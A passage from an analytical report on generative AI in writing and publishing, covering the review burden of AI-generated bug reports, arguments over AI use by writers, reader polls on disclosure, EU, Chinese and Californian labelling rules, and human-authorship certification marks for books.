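In a July 2025 blog post, Stenberg wrote that each report of a security flaw in curl occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours. If each report took three person-hours in all, the team spent 18 person-hours for every real flaw in 2024, when one report in six was valid. At one in twenty, which was better than the actual rate in 2025, it would have spent 60. A person who pasted the code into a chatbot to generate a report spent a few minutes and might collect a reward.

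AI output can burden a project without being bad, because someone still has to read it, even if an experienced developer submitted it. Yang and colleagues describe how a member of the steering committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, submitted a 19,000-line change generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

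The argument holds only in part as models improve. If half of curl's reports were valid, the team would spend six hours per real flaw, less than it did before chatbots caused any trouble, and most people would consider that worthwhile. But better tools also attract more reports, and the team's total hours depend on how many arrive. By April 2026, Stenberg said the nonsense had largely given way to a flood of reports, many of them very good, which took up hours of his day. Correct reports can overwhelm a volunteer too, though handling them makes the software safer.

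Models can also take over some of the judging. A program can test a patch or try to reproduce a reported flaw before a person looks at it, which undermines the second premise for much of software. The premise is stronger for fiction, because a magazine editor who asked a model to rank a thousand stories would have to trust its taste, and the editor's own taste is much of what a magazine offers its readers.

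Even where all four premises hold, they support a duty to check work before submitting it, and sometimes a limit on how much one person may submit, but not a refusal of generative AI. Someone who reproduces a flaw, writes the fix and tests it has done the checking, whatever tool found the flaw.

### The case for using it

Defenders of generative AI often argue that it makes writing more accessible. A novelist who can't type for long can dictate a rough draft and have a model tidy it, and a dyslexic writer can ask it to find errors that a spell-checker misses. In September 2024 the organisers of NaNoWriMo, an annual challenge to write a novel in a month, went further and said that condemning AI outright had "classist and ableist undertones". Disabled writers were among the angriest critics, replying that disabled people had always written books and that the statement implied they couldn't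 do so without AI.

The critics were right about the insult, but a tool that one disabled author finds demeaning may let another finish a book. Most of these uses leave the author in charge of the content, so they hardly conflict with the communication argument. The consent argument still applies, although someone might reasonably hold that a serious need outweighs the user's small part in a past wrong.

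For people who write in a second language, the disadvantage is easier to measure, at least in science. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists and reported in 2023 that non-native speakers of English were about two and a half times as likely as native speakers to have had a paper rejected because of the writing. A model that corrects the English removes a barrier unrelated to the quality of the research. The gain is less clear in fiction, where an editor may value the slight strangeness of a second-language writer's prose, which a chatbot will probably remove.

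Productivity is the most common reason for using the tools. In an experiment that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, people with a chatbot finished writing tasks about 40% faster, and the less skilled gained the most. Friedman sees the same motive among agents and editors, who work long hours for modest pay and would like more time for their authors. Refusing such help directly reduces what freelancers who charge by the piece can earn.

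However, speed can lower the standard of the finished work. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave professional illustrators AI assistance in an experiment reported in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. The pictures improved quickly at first, but further effort added much less than it would have without AI. A significant number of illustrators chose to stop early and accept a worse final picture. That was a sensible decision for each of them, but a client who wanted the best possible picture would have reason to complain.

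Some writers value the tools for reasons other than speed. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a novelist with seven published books and a 33-year career describes a novel that stalled in 2017 and credits language models with making writing fun again. One person's experience is weak evidence about writers in general, but it counts against the idea that only people who can't write want the help.

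The broadest defence of generative AI is that a work should be judged by its quality, whatever its origin. Readers don't normally ask whether a novelist found a sentence hard or easy to write. The critic Roland Barthes argued in 1967 that a text's meaning lies with its readers, not its author. On this view, blind comparisons are the fairest tests available, and participants preferred the machine-made work in several of them.

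But it is unclear whose judgement of quality should count. The general readers in Chakrabarty's experiment barely agreed about which passages were better, while the trained readers agreed moderately well and initially preferred the human ones. A defender of generative AI can answer that readers have always disagreed and that each should be free to choose. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep machine-written novels away from people who enjoy them.

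Judging work by its quality does not answer the consent or livelihood arguments, since an excellent book may come from a model trained on pirated books and may take sales from the people who wrote them. It also does not help curl's security team, because finding out whether a report is any good is the part that takes the most work.

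## Who wants labels and what the law requires

People who see nothing wrong with using generative AI may still think writers should disclose it. In polls, most readers say they want this disclosure for books, but the law requires it for very little text. In the European Union, the duty to label text visibly applies mainly to public information that no competent person has checked. California's AI transparency act does not apply to text, and China's rules cover the most text.

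### What readers say they want

Book Insights, a company that studies American book buyers and works with publishers, released the first results of a large survey in October 2026. The American librarian Becky Spratford (2026) reports in *Understanding How Our Readers Feel About AI* that 85% of buyers said "a book should disclose if AI was used in writing it". Demand for disclosure was similar across age groups, even though comfort with AI differed sharply. Spratford, who wants no AI in anything she reads, was concerned that so many buyers accept AI as long as the book discloses it.

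The age pattern suggests that people want labels for reasons besides avoiding AI. If avoiding AI were the only reason, the age groups most comfortable with AI should have been less keen on disclosure.

Three other surveys covered related questions. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Readers Want AI Disclosure, Says YouGov Poll Conducted with Black Château Enterprises* describes a poll by the research firm YouGov and a publicity company. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, surveyed people in six countries in 2024.

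| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Book Insights, US book buyers | Should a book disclose that its author used AI in writing it? | 85% yes |
| YouGov and Black Château | Do you want to know, before reading, whether AI played a part at any stage, from outlining to copy-editing? | 56% always |
| Pew, US adults | How important is it to be able to tell whether AI or people made pictures, videos or text? | 76% extremely or very important |
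| Reuters Institute, six countries | Which uses of AI in news should publishers disclose? | 47% writing an article, 32% correcting spelling and grammar, 5% none |

The survey results differ partly because the questions were different. A reader who wants to know about generated chapters but doesn't care about copy-editing could agree with the Book Insights statement and still not choose "always" in the YouGov poll. Many professional writers also distinguish between generated text and copy-editing. Pew asked about text together with pictures and videos, so someone who worries about fake videos but not about novels would have called the matter important. The Reuters Institute asked people to choose from a list, and people usually select fewer items that way than they would accept if asked about each one separately.

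None of these questions required respondents to weigh a label against a higher book price, lost cover space or giving up a novel they were looking forward to. Some of the 85% would study a label before every purchase, while others would never look at one. The answers also don't establish what the label should say, because "used in writing it" could mean anything from one query about Victorian trains to a whole generated manuscript.

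There is less evidence about money. When the Reuters Institute asked about news produced mostly by AI, far more people thought it would be less worth paying for than thought it would be worth more, but they were only giving opinions about a hypothetical purchase. In an experiment reported in 2025, the economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson tested what people would actually give up. About 650 Americans read the first half of a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of them that a model had written it and the rest that Brown had. To read the ending, participants had to give up part of their fee or spend time copying out text.

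Participants who knew about the AI offered about as much money and time as those who believed Brown was the author. Afterwards, nearly 40% said they would have paid less for a story written by AI. This gap between what people said and what they did is a good reason to discount the polls. But somebody halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. A label might matter more to a shopper choosing between two novels they haven't started.

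Machine-written books' growing share of genre fiction sales shows that many readers get something from the text, but not that they are indifferent to its origin, because the books the researchers sampled carried no disclosure. Some of the literary professionals in the University of Cambridge study expect a two-tier market in which the human-written novel becomes a "luxury item" and generated fiction is cheap or free. In such a market, the price difference would measure how much origin is worth to readers, but only if buyers could tell the two apart.

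### The right to know

The case for compulsory disclosure doesn't need every reader to care, or to pay extra. It is an argument about what sellers owe their customers:

1. Many readers care whether a person or a model wrote a text.
2. They cannot find this out for themselves.
3. The seller can tell them at little cost.
4. Sellers should disclose facts that matter to buyers if buyers cannot discover them and disclosure is cheap.

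The polls support the claim that readers care, but only in a weak sense. Some readers would also like to know an author's politics, or whether a celebrity's memoir had a ghostwriter, and publishers don't have to disclose either. Defenders of labels therefore need to explain why AI is different. Their best explanation is probably that buyers assume a person wrote the book, so a publisher who doesn't disclose that a novel was generated may leave them with a false belief rather than just uninformed. This reason weakens as generated books become common and people stop making the assumption. It also applies to ghostwritten books, which the law doesn't require publishers to label even though buyers may be misled about who wrote them.

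Many authors would object that how they write is their own business. On this view, the reader buys a text, not an account of how it was written. Some also have private reasons for using a model. A novelist who dictates to one because of a painful illness might not want to be asked about the illness.

However, sellers of other goods have to disclose facts about production that customers cannot see or taste. In the EU, a code on each egg shows whether the hen lived in a cage. Farmers can't keep this private, because many customers care how hens are kept. The same reasoning applies to books if a buyer objects to how AI companies obtained their training data or wants contact with a human author. A brief label such as "This text contains AI-generated passages" doesn't disclose the novelist's illness or the number of drafts.

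Another objection is that nobody labels a book for being written in a word processor. The usual answer is that a word processor records the author's words, while a model chooses them. That distinction held in 2015, but word processors now include models that can write the next paragraph. A workable rule therefore has to depend on what the software did rather than the kind of program it was, and institutions already disagree about that.

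The comparison does count against labelling every use. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% a year later, while weekly use rose from 12% to 17%. If any use required a label, and most authors eventually used a model to check their punctuation, nearly every book would carry the same notice and readers would learn little from it.

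The claim that readers can't discover a text's origin is the strongest of the four. In the Villanova experiment, people did no better than chance at picking out ChatGPT's stories. *Consumer Response to AI Generated Book*, from the German market research institute NIM, likewise describes book buyers as uncertain and wanting more openness about where content comes from. Readers can usually judge from a sample whether they enjoy the prose, so only readers who care about a text's origin need a label.

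Printing a one-sentence label costs almost nothing. Amazon already asks its self-publishing authors about generated text, so it could show the answers to shoppers without collecting anything new. Making sure the label is accurate may cost more, because a publisher has to ask the author, the translator and the copy-editor, and some of them won't know exactly which sentences a program changed. Disclosure may also reduce sales. The label is working as intended if it turns away readers who don't want generated text, but honest authors lose sales unfairly if readers wrongly assume that an AI-assisted book is worthless.

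Even if all this is right, the law may not need to intervene. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that sellers have a reason to disclose favourable facts about their goods voluntarily. Suppose buyers would pay $10 for a novel they knew a person had written and $4 for one they knew a model had written. If half of all novels are of each kind and none has a label, buyers will pay about $7 for any of them. A human author can then gain $3 by adding a truthful label. Once every human author has done so, buyers conclude that the unlabelled books are machine-written and pay $4 for them.

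This works only if buyers can trust the label. If the publisher of a generated novel can call it human-written without risk, that publisher will. Every book then has the same label, and the price returns to $7. A legal duty with fines makes lying more expensive, but only to the extent that an inspector can catch the liar. The right-to-know argument therefore justifies asking sellers to state plainly whether the wording was generated. It is a much weaker argument for disclosing every use of a model, and it justifies a law only if someone can enforce it.

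### Text under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates two duties that affect text. Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must put machine-readable marks in the output and give people a way to detect them. Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use the systems, must put a visible label on some of the text they publish. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt.

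A deployer must label generated or manipulated text that it publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret public interest to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. Their examples include a generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council, a lifestyle article on diets for a disease, and a weather warning on social media.

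The Commission gives generated fantasy novels as an example of text the rule doesn't cover. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary advertising copy or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. A generated book about climate change needs a label if its author self-publishes it and nobody competent has reviewed it. But the online shop that sells the book isn't responsible for labelling it, because the shop only distributes it.

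Even text on matters of public interest needs no visible label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and if a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's standard for the review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and at least check the facts. A grammar correction, an editor's quick approval or a check by another AI system is not enough. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the text loses the exception. A human-written article that a model translated qualifies if a person reviewed the translation.

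This exception depends on who takes responsibility for the words, while most definitions used by writers' organisations depend on who chose them. A newspaper could generate a whole article with a model, check each fact carefully and publish it without telling readers about the model. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception and misinformation, the main purpose the Commission gives, because a checked article is less likely to mislead readers about the world. It doesn't help readers who want to know whether a person wrote the article. The AI Act doesn't provide what 85% of American book buyers say they want, because it leaves out novels and exempts properly edited non-fiction.

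The provider's duty is wider in that it applies to almost any kind of generated text, including fiction, and the editorial exception doesn't remove it. But it excludes source code and its comments, standard editing such as spelling and grammar correction, and very short outputs such as single words. A developer's generated patch therefore needs no mark under the AI Act, even if the project receiving it requires disclosure.

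A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. According to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers should normally use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark under the code. One is enough for plain text, which can't carry attached data, and text below 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark. Providers must also offer a detection tool that is free for most users. For visible labels, publishers may use an EU icon with the letters "AI" and may add the word "generated" or "modified". They must put the icon where readers will notice it at once, not in the terms and conditions.

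News organisations can use their existing procedures to qualify for the editorial exception, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Other signatories must document how they review text but need not record each check. This reasonably limits paperwork, but it will make it hard for a regulator to establish whether anyone checked a particular article.

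The code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 219 had signed the part on visible labels. The second group includes several Lithuanian and Greek news sites but none of the big international book publishers. Those publishers have little reason to sign, because the labelling duty doesn't cover novels and exempts text that has gone through an editor, as most of their non-fiction does. Signing is voluntary, but an organisation that doesn't sign must show regulators that its own methods are adequate.

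Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, could be read as giving publishers the same extra time for visible labels, but the guidelines limit the delay to the providers' marks. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

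Text published before 2 August 2026 needs no label. An article generated by a model in July but published in September needs one, unless the editorial exception applies.

A large company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower, so a publisher with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can say authoritatively what Article 50 means, and it could read "human review" more strictly or more loosely than the Commission does. In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved only the guidelines' content and postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's website now offers the translations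 and describes the guidelines as adopted.

### China and the American states

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them with three other government bodies. The rules require explicit labels, which people can see, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data. To label text explicitly, the AI service can put words or a symbol at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, or display a notice beside the text. The implicit label identifies the content as AI-generated and names the company that produced it.

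The duties also apply to users and online platforms. Anyone who posts generated content on a platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform must check the file for an implicit label. If it finds one, it tells readers that the content is generated. If it finds none but the user has declared the use of AI, it tells them that the content may be generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being generated. A platform could therefore put a warning on something a person wrote. The EU, by contrast, leaves visible labelling of text to whoever used the AI.

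A Chinese user can ask the AI service for a copy without a visible label. The service may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, and it must keep a record for at least six months. The rules make no exception for fiction or for text that an editor has reviewed. They also don't specify how much rewriting turns generated text into the author's own, so a novelist who heavily revises a chatbot's chapters would face the same uncertainty in China as under the rules of most writers' organisations.

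The California AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a detection tool and to mark what their systems produce. It covers only images, video and audio, so an AI company can comply and still leave every generated article and novel unmarked. A 2025 amendment postponed the act's start to 2 August 2026, the date on which Article 50 took effect in Europe. The amendment also added duties for large platforms and camera makers, but it did not extend the act to text.

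Some state laws cover text in conversation. An older California law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires certain businesses to tell customers they are talking to AI if they ask. Neither law covers published books or articles. A bill introduced in New York in early 2026, the FAIR News Act, would require labels on news substantially created by generative AI, along with human review. It would give readers more information than the European rule does, because human review wouldn't remove the need for a label.

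A law of that kind would probably face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to tell newspapers what to print, and in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made them publish replies from political candidates they had criticised. A short factual notice is less intrusive than a candidate's reply, and courts have accepted factual disclosures in advertising, but news isn't advertising, so the outcome is uncertain. False claims of human authorship are easier to challenge, because a publisher who advertises a generated book as "written entirely by a human" risks breaking ordinary consumer protection law even without a statute about AI.

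### One news article under three sets of rules

Suppose a local news site asks a chatbot to draft a report on a council's vote to close a library, working from the minutes. A reporter checks the draft against the minutes, corrects two figures, phones a councillor for a quotation and rewrites the opening. The editor reads and approves the result. The site publishes the article on its pages and posts the full text on social media.

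| What the people at the site did | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the facts and edited the draft | No visible label | Label | No label |
| Corrected only the spelling | Visible label | Label | No label |
| Wrote the article and used a model to check the spelling | No visible label | Unclear | No label |

In the EU, the site is the deployer and a library closure is clearly a matter of public interest, so the article would need a label if the reporter hadn't checked it and the publisher didn't take editorial responsibility for it. The site should let readers find out who holds that responsibility. If the editor later has a model cut the article to half its length for phone users, the short version needs a fresh review or a label. The company behind the chatbot must still watermark the draft. Some of the watermark may survive the reporter's changes, so a reader with the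 company's detection tool could find out that a chatbot was used, even though the site had no duty to disclose it.

In China, the chatbot's draft comes with a label, and the site must declare that the article contains generated text when it posts it on a platform such as Weibo. The reporter's work doesn't change these requirements unless the rewriting is so extensive that the text no longer counts as generated. In California, the site can publish any of the three versions without a label, and the chatbot's maker doesn't have to mark the draft.

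The EU rule is the most useful for judging how likely an article is to be accurate, because a missing label should mean that somebody checked it. Readers who want to know whether a person wrote the article learn more from the Chinese rule, although its label doesn't show whether the article was carefully checked or only spell-checked.

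## Marks that certify human authorship

These laws do little to help readers who want a novel written by a person, and Amazon does not show shoppers what authors tell it about AI-generated text. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild gave this lack of public labelling as the reason for the Guild's mark, in a reply that Friedman published in March 2026. The Guild had failed to persuade Congress or Amazon to require a public label on machine-written books, and some members asked for a way to label their own books instead.

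### How authors get a mark

To get the American mark, an author registers a title with the Authors Guild and signs a licence. Non-members also pay $10 and prove their identity. Members pay nothing beyond their dues, and the Guild checked their identities when they joined. If a book has several authors, all of them must sign before any can download the mark, according to the Guild. The Guild then lists the book in its public database.

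The Authors Guild does not read the manuscripts it certifies. Non-members have been able to apply since March 2026, and an author can register up to ten titles a year without special permission, according to the Guild. Publishers approved by the Guild can buy certifications in batches. One registration covers the hardback, paperback and e-book, and never needs renewing.

The same logo can mean different things on different books, because registrations stay valid when the rules change. Authors who registered before the Authors Guild removed brainstorming and outlining from its list of permitted AI uses agreed to looser terms, and readers can't tell from the cover which terms applied.

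In Britain, members of the Society of Authors who sign a declaration may use the logo, and their books appear in a searchable database. The label is about the size of a barcode, according to The Blog Herald's *The Society of Authors just launched a label* (2026). Dillon reports that the Society wants to include illustrated works and eventually non-members.

Members of the Writers' Union of Canada register through its website. They supply the title, publisher, year, ISBN or Amazon number, cover image and a short description, then make the legal declaration. The union provides a digital logo for new printings but no stickers for copies already in shops. It accepts only books published since 2020 because, it says, machine-written books from before then are "exceedingly rare to non-existent".

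Books By People, a British start-up, reviews manuscripts and their revision history. According to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, a publisher fills in a questionnaire about its AI policies, becomes a member and submits individual titles. A book that passes gets a mark and an entry in a public directory, which readers can reach through a QR code.

The company seems to have tightened this process. When it launched in October 2025, it certified publishers as a whole and looked only at sample titles, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). By September 2026 it was interviewing publishers and examining each book, as Digi.no's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur* reports. Britain's Intellectual Property Office approved the rules for using the mark, but this approval does not mean that officials tested whether the review would catch a generated novel.

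The newest mark from publishers themselves is a joint label that 18 German-language children's publishers, including Ravensburger and the children's imprints of Penguin Random House, presented at the Frankfurt Book Fair on 9 October 2026 (Hesse, 2026, *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein*, roughly "18 children's publishers introduce a joint anti-AI label"). The publishers promise that people wrote the text, artists made the illustrations and an editor checked the result. They may still use AI for research and internal work. The label covers illustrations as well as text, while the marks from the three writers' organisations cover only text.

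| Mark | Who applies | Cost | Check before the mark appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | Author, or approved publisher | Free to members; $10 a title for other authors | Identity only |
| Society of Authors | Member | Requires membership | Signed declaration |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Member who is the sole author | Requires membership | Legal declaration |
| Books By People | Publisher | Requires company membership | Review of drafts, creation accounts and text |
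| German children's publishers | Participating publisher | Publisher's own commitment | Publisher's own editing; apparently no outside check |

### What happens to a false claim

People can misuse the American mark in two ways, and the much easier one to catch is copying the logo without registering the book. The logo is a certification mark, a kind of trademark that its owner licenses for goods that meet a standard. If a book carries the logo but isn't in the database, the Guild can act against the seller for trademark infringement without having to show how the book was written.

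The second way is to register an AI-generated book and lie in the licence agreement. According to the Guild, this is a breach of contract, an infringement of the mark and a fraud on buyers, and could lead to significant damages. But the Guild would first need evidence that a model wrote the text. It relies on its staff to monitor and on authors and readers to report, and says it may adopt a detector if it finds a fair and reliable one.

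The Guild owns the logo, but the words "Human Authored" alone are not protected. A publisher could print them on an AI-generated novel without the logo and would be subject only to ordinary consumer law.

The Guild has its own reason to pursue cheats, because the owner of a certification mark can lose it by failing to control its use. But Rasenberger told Friedman that any lawsuit costs at least six figures and that the Guild has no "litigation war chest". It plans to save part of the $10 fees for lawyers. Even if it could save every fee in full, a $100,000 lawsuit would use up the fees from 10,000 titles, and the identity check takes about $2 of each new non-member's first fee. Letters to authors and requests to retailers to remove books are much cheaper, and will presumably be the usual response.

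### How many books carry the marks

The Guild's latest figures are from March 2026, when Rasenberger said that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. The table compares the schemes with the size of each organisation.

| Scheme | Date | Authors | Books | Members | Authors as a share of members |
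|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors Guild | March 2026 | Over 3,000 | 5,000 | Over 15,000 | About 20% |
| Society of Authors | September 2026 | Over 1,400 | Over 2,000 | 12,500 in early 2024 | About 11% |
| Writers' Union of Canada | The morning after its launch in November 2026 | Close to 100 | Not published | Almost 3,000 | About 3% |

The British share is not obviously worse than the American one, because the British scheme had been running for six months and the American scheme for 14. The Canadian figure is too early to compare with either. These shares understate uptake among authors who could use the marks, because some members have published nothing since 2020 or write only articles or scripts.

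An earlier American count casts some doubt on the March figure. About 1,250 authors had registered almost 4,000 titles by December 2025, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training certificates. If both counts are right, some 1,750 more authors joined in the next three months but added only about 1,000 titles. That is hardly possible unless many books had several authors or some authors had not registered a book. The March figure may include people who had opened an account but not yet finished a registration.

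The marked books are a small share of the whole book market. Publishers and self-publishing authors registered about 4.17 million titles in the United States in 2025, and 5,000 is roughly one for every 830 of those. The comparison is rough. The Guild's count includes older books and unpublished manuscripts, which makes uptake look higher than it is. Other factors make it look lower. Counts of new titles often list the hardback, paperback and e-book separately, while the Guild counts them once. The 4.17 million also include machine-written books, which cannot qualify, and books by non-members, who could not apply in 2025. Even if nine-tenths of the titles were duplicates or ineligible, the marked books would amount to little more than 1% of the rest.

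Registrations may be concentrated in genres where authors feel most threatened. Romance is among the genres with the most competition from generated novels, and Society staff who attended the Romantic Novelists' Association conference in July reported that most of the members they met had registered their books. Authors who had registered were probably keener to talk to the staff, however, so this sample may overstate the registration rate.

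Authors also register for reasons other than sales. The Society uses the scheme to press the government for compulsory labels, and also asks authors who register to sign a petition about training data. One author who commented on Friedman's article had signed up in 2025 despite some cynicism, and wrote that "it makes me feel less alone" and that they were glad to be aligned with an organisation that discerning readers trust.

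### Bookshops and sales

A mark can affect sales only if shoppers see it. The writer Caitlin Davies announced that the paperback of *Private Inquiries*, due in May 2026, would be the first History Press title with the logo on its copyright page. But few people read a copyright page before buying a book.

Online shoppers usually see the mark only if it is part of the cover image. AI CERTs reports that early users of the American scheme found no search filter for it at retailers. Books By People lets publishers add a book's certification to the data they send to shops, and the German publishers can do the same with their label. Retailers could use this data to build a filter, but there is no good evidence that any large bookseller has done so, or that bookshops shelve or display marked books separately.

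Friedman wrote in March 2026 that no study had shown a higher market value for certified books, and none seems to have appeared since. Comparing the sales of marked and unmarked books would not show whether the mark itself increases sales, because authors who register their books may also promote them more. A retailer could learn more by showing the mark to a random half of its visitors and comparing how many in each half bought the book.

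For now, authors have to guess whether the mark will earn back its $10 fee. An author who earns $3 a copy needs four extra sales to recover it. A self-published novelist might reasonably pay the fee, but even four sales are uncertain without a filter to bring in readers who look for the mark.

### When lying costs more than it earns

Suppose a novelist has published a generated book, and a human-made mark would add $1,000 in sales for a $10 fee. Lying earns $990. If exposure would cost the novelist $20,000 in lost contracts, refunds and damages, the lie pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 990/20,000, or about 5%. In general, a mark deters a cheat who cares only about money when

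p × L > G − F,

where p is the added chance of exposure, L the loss that follows, G the extra sales and F the fee. This assumes that the cheat keeps whatever the book earned before anyone found out.

The result depends heavily on how much the cheat has to lose:

| Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed to deter the cheat |
|---|---|
| $500 | Even certain exposure is not enough |
| $5,000 | About 20% |
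| $20,000 | About 5% |
| $200,000 | About 0.5% |

The Guild is unlikely to spend six figures suing the author of a novel that sold 300 copies. The liability of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" that Rasenberger describes would make even a tiny risk of exposure frightening, but most authors more realistically risk damage to their careers. McGrath reports that after Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a publisher in Quebec cut ties with an author accused of using AI to write his first novel. That risk is therefore more likely to deter an author with a publisher and a public reputation than a self-publisher with a dozen pen names, who loses little by dropping a disgraced one.

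The identity check ties the licence to a real person, so the Guild could refuse that person's later applications under any pen name. Together with the fee and the yearly limit, it also makes cheating in bulk inconvenient. Certifying 500 generated novels in a year would require 50 verified identities and $5,000. But a person with one generated novel faces the same $10 fee as an honest author, so the fee does nothing to separate the two.

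A signal separates two groups if it costs one of them more than the other, as the economist Michael Spence explained in 1973. With these marks, the extra cost to liars comes almost entirely from the risk of exposure, but honest authors also risk being falsely accused. If a mark gave an honest novelist an added 5% chance of a false accusation, with the same $20,000 loss, it would no longer be worth having. Making accusations easier therefore deters honest authors as well as liars, unless the accusations are accurate.

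John Degen, head of the Canadian union, wrote in The Book (and Bird) Room that much of the early effort to expose AI users had targeted emerging authors of colour who had won prizes or contracts. If he is right, honest authors in that group would run a greater risk of accusation than other honest authors by drawing attention to how they write.

The marks would also become harder to protect if readers came to value them. While a mark adds almost nothing to sales, hardly anyone has a financial reason to lie about it, so the current registrations may be mostly honest. If a mark added $10,000 to a book's sales, the same $20,000 loss would deter cheats only if they faced about a 50% chance of exposure. No writers' organisation can come close to that rate by waiting for complaints.

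### The dispute over self-certification

Friedman, who is a member of the Guild and has a marketing partnership with it, mainly objects that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". Friedman worries less about scammers than about established authors who are not candid or who believe that their own use of AI is acceptable. After talking to small presses that had run their authors' work through a detector, Friedman guessed that 25% to 50% of works, especially non-fiction, contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The estimate includes assistance that the Guild allows.

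Rasenberger replied that most authors are honest and afraid of liability, and that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises. The Guild points out that publishers, too, accept an author's warranty that a book is original without checking it. The comparison is only partly fair, because a publisher deals with the author directly, can question a suspicious draft and may be able to reclaim an advance. A reader who paid $15 for a novel can do none of this and has little reason to sue. Rasenberger also compares the mark with labels such as Energy Star, but that example is less helpful because manufacturers must have their appliances tested to get the label.

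A mark certifying human authorship can be informative even if some people lie to get it. Suppose people wrote 700 of 1,000 new books and models wrote the other 300. If 40% of the human-written books and 5% of the generated ones are registered for the mark, 280 of the 295 marked books are human-written. A marked book then has a 95% chance of being human-written, compared with 70% for a book chosen at random. If generated books were registered at the same rate as human-written ones, the mark would not help readers tell them apart.

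Friedman's point about authors who misjudge their own use is harder to answer, because legal threats deter only people who know they are lying. An author who let a chatbot rewrite a few paragraphs and considers that editing will sign the agreement in good faith. Plainer questions at registration would probably prevent more of these mistakes than larger penalties. For example, an author can answer "Did a model rewrite any full sentences?" more accurately than they can judge whether the amount of generated text was trifling.

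Friedman quotes another author who asked whether shoppers who see the mark on some books will assume that AI created all the others. At present that assumption would be wrong. If only 1% of the human authors in the example registered, and none of the others, an unmarked book would still have a 69.8% chance of being human-written, almost the same as before. If 40% of the human authors and 5% of the others registered, the chance would fall to about 60%. Human authors who can't or don't want to join a scheme would then start to be at a disadvantage, and the mark would no longer feel entirely voluntary.

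Friedman also suspects that the mark appeals to authors who are angry or insecure, and that advertising one's humanity "may be a sign of weakness". An author writing in Fortune (2026) about disclosing AI use in a memoir quotes Friedman's general position, which is to let writers choose their tools and to judge the output. That is a reason not to require marks, but readers who care how a book was made may still want them. Friedman's copy-editor, Nicole Klungle, who reads a lot of fiction, would value a human-authored signal if it meant more than that the author had "passed the captcha".

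Degen regards the declaration as a promise and rejects the demand for proof. Degen registered the crime novel *Seldom Seen Road* under the British scheme and described it to a committee of the Senate of Canada as one of the first books in the world to carry the label. Years of drafts could support the claim, but Degen has no interest in a "prove you're human" contest. Just after watching people queue for up to an hour in the sun to enter the Guadalajara book fair, Degen wrote that the label was for those readers, not for critics or prize juries.

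This argument is a good defence of an author's right to make the promise and to refuse to hand over private drafts to anyone who asks, but a weaker defence of a logo. Readers who already follow Degen's work have reason to believe the promise, and would believe it just as well in a sentence on the back cover. Someone who picks up a first novel by a stranger knows nothing about the author's honesty, and so depends on the organisation behind the logo. A shared mark adds a public register to the personal promise, and somebody who might act if the promise is false.

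Books By People sells its review as an alternative to "trust-based labels". Looking at drafts should make lying harder, since a cheat has to produce a plausible history as well as a finished book. But one software developer who commented on Friedman's article warned that writers can fake revisions, and a model could help with that. The review also takes more work than a signature, which may matter to a small press with a tight schedule.

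Austrian publishers reportedly preferred disclosure in contracts to a sticker. This account comes second-hand from Entangled Text, which cites the Austrian news agency APA and has an interest in opposing such stickers, so the publishers' reasons may have been more complicated. A contract lets a publisher question the author before the book appears and refuse to publish it if the answers are false. The German children's publishers will need similar answers from their authors before they can honestly print their label.

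## How often AI use is disclosed

Most institutions that require disclosure of AI use, including publishers, rely on people to report it themselves. Researchers who have compared disclosure with estimated use have found that people use AI far more often than they disclose it. Disclosure is much more common when a form asks about AI directly.

### Books

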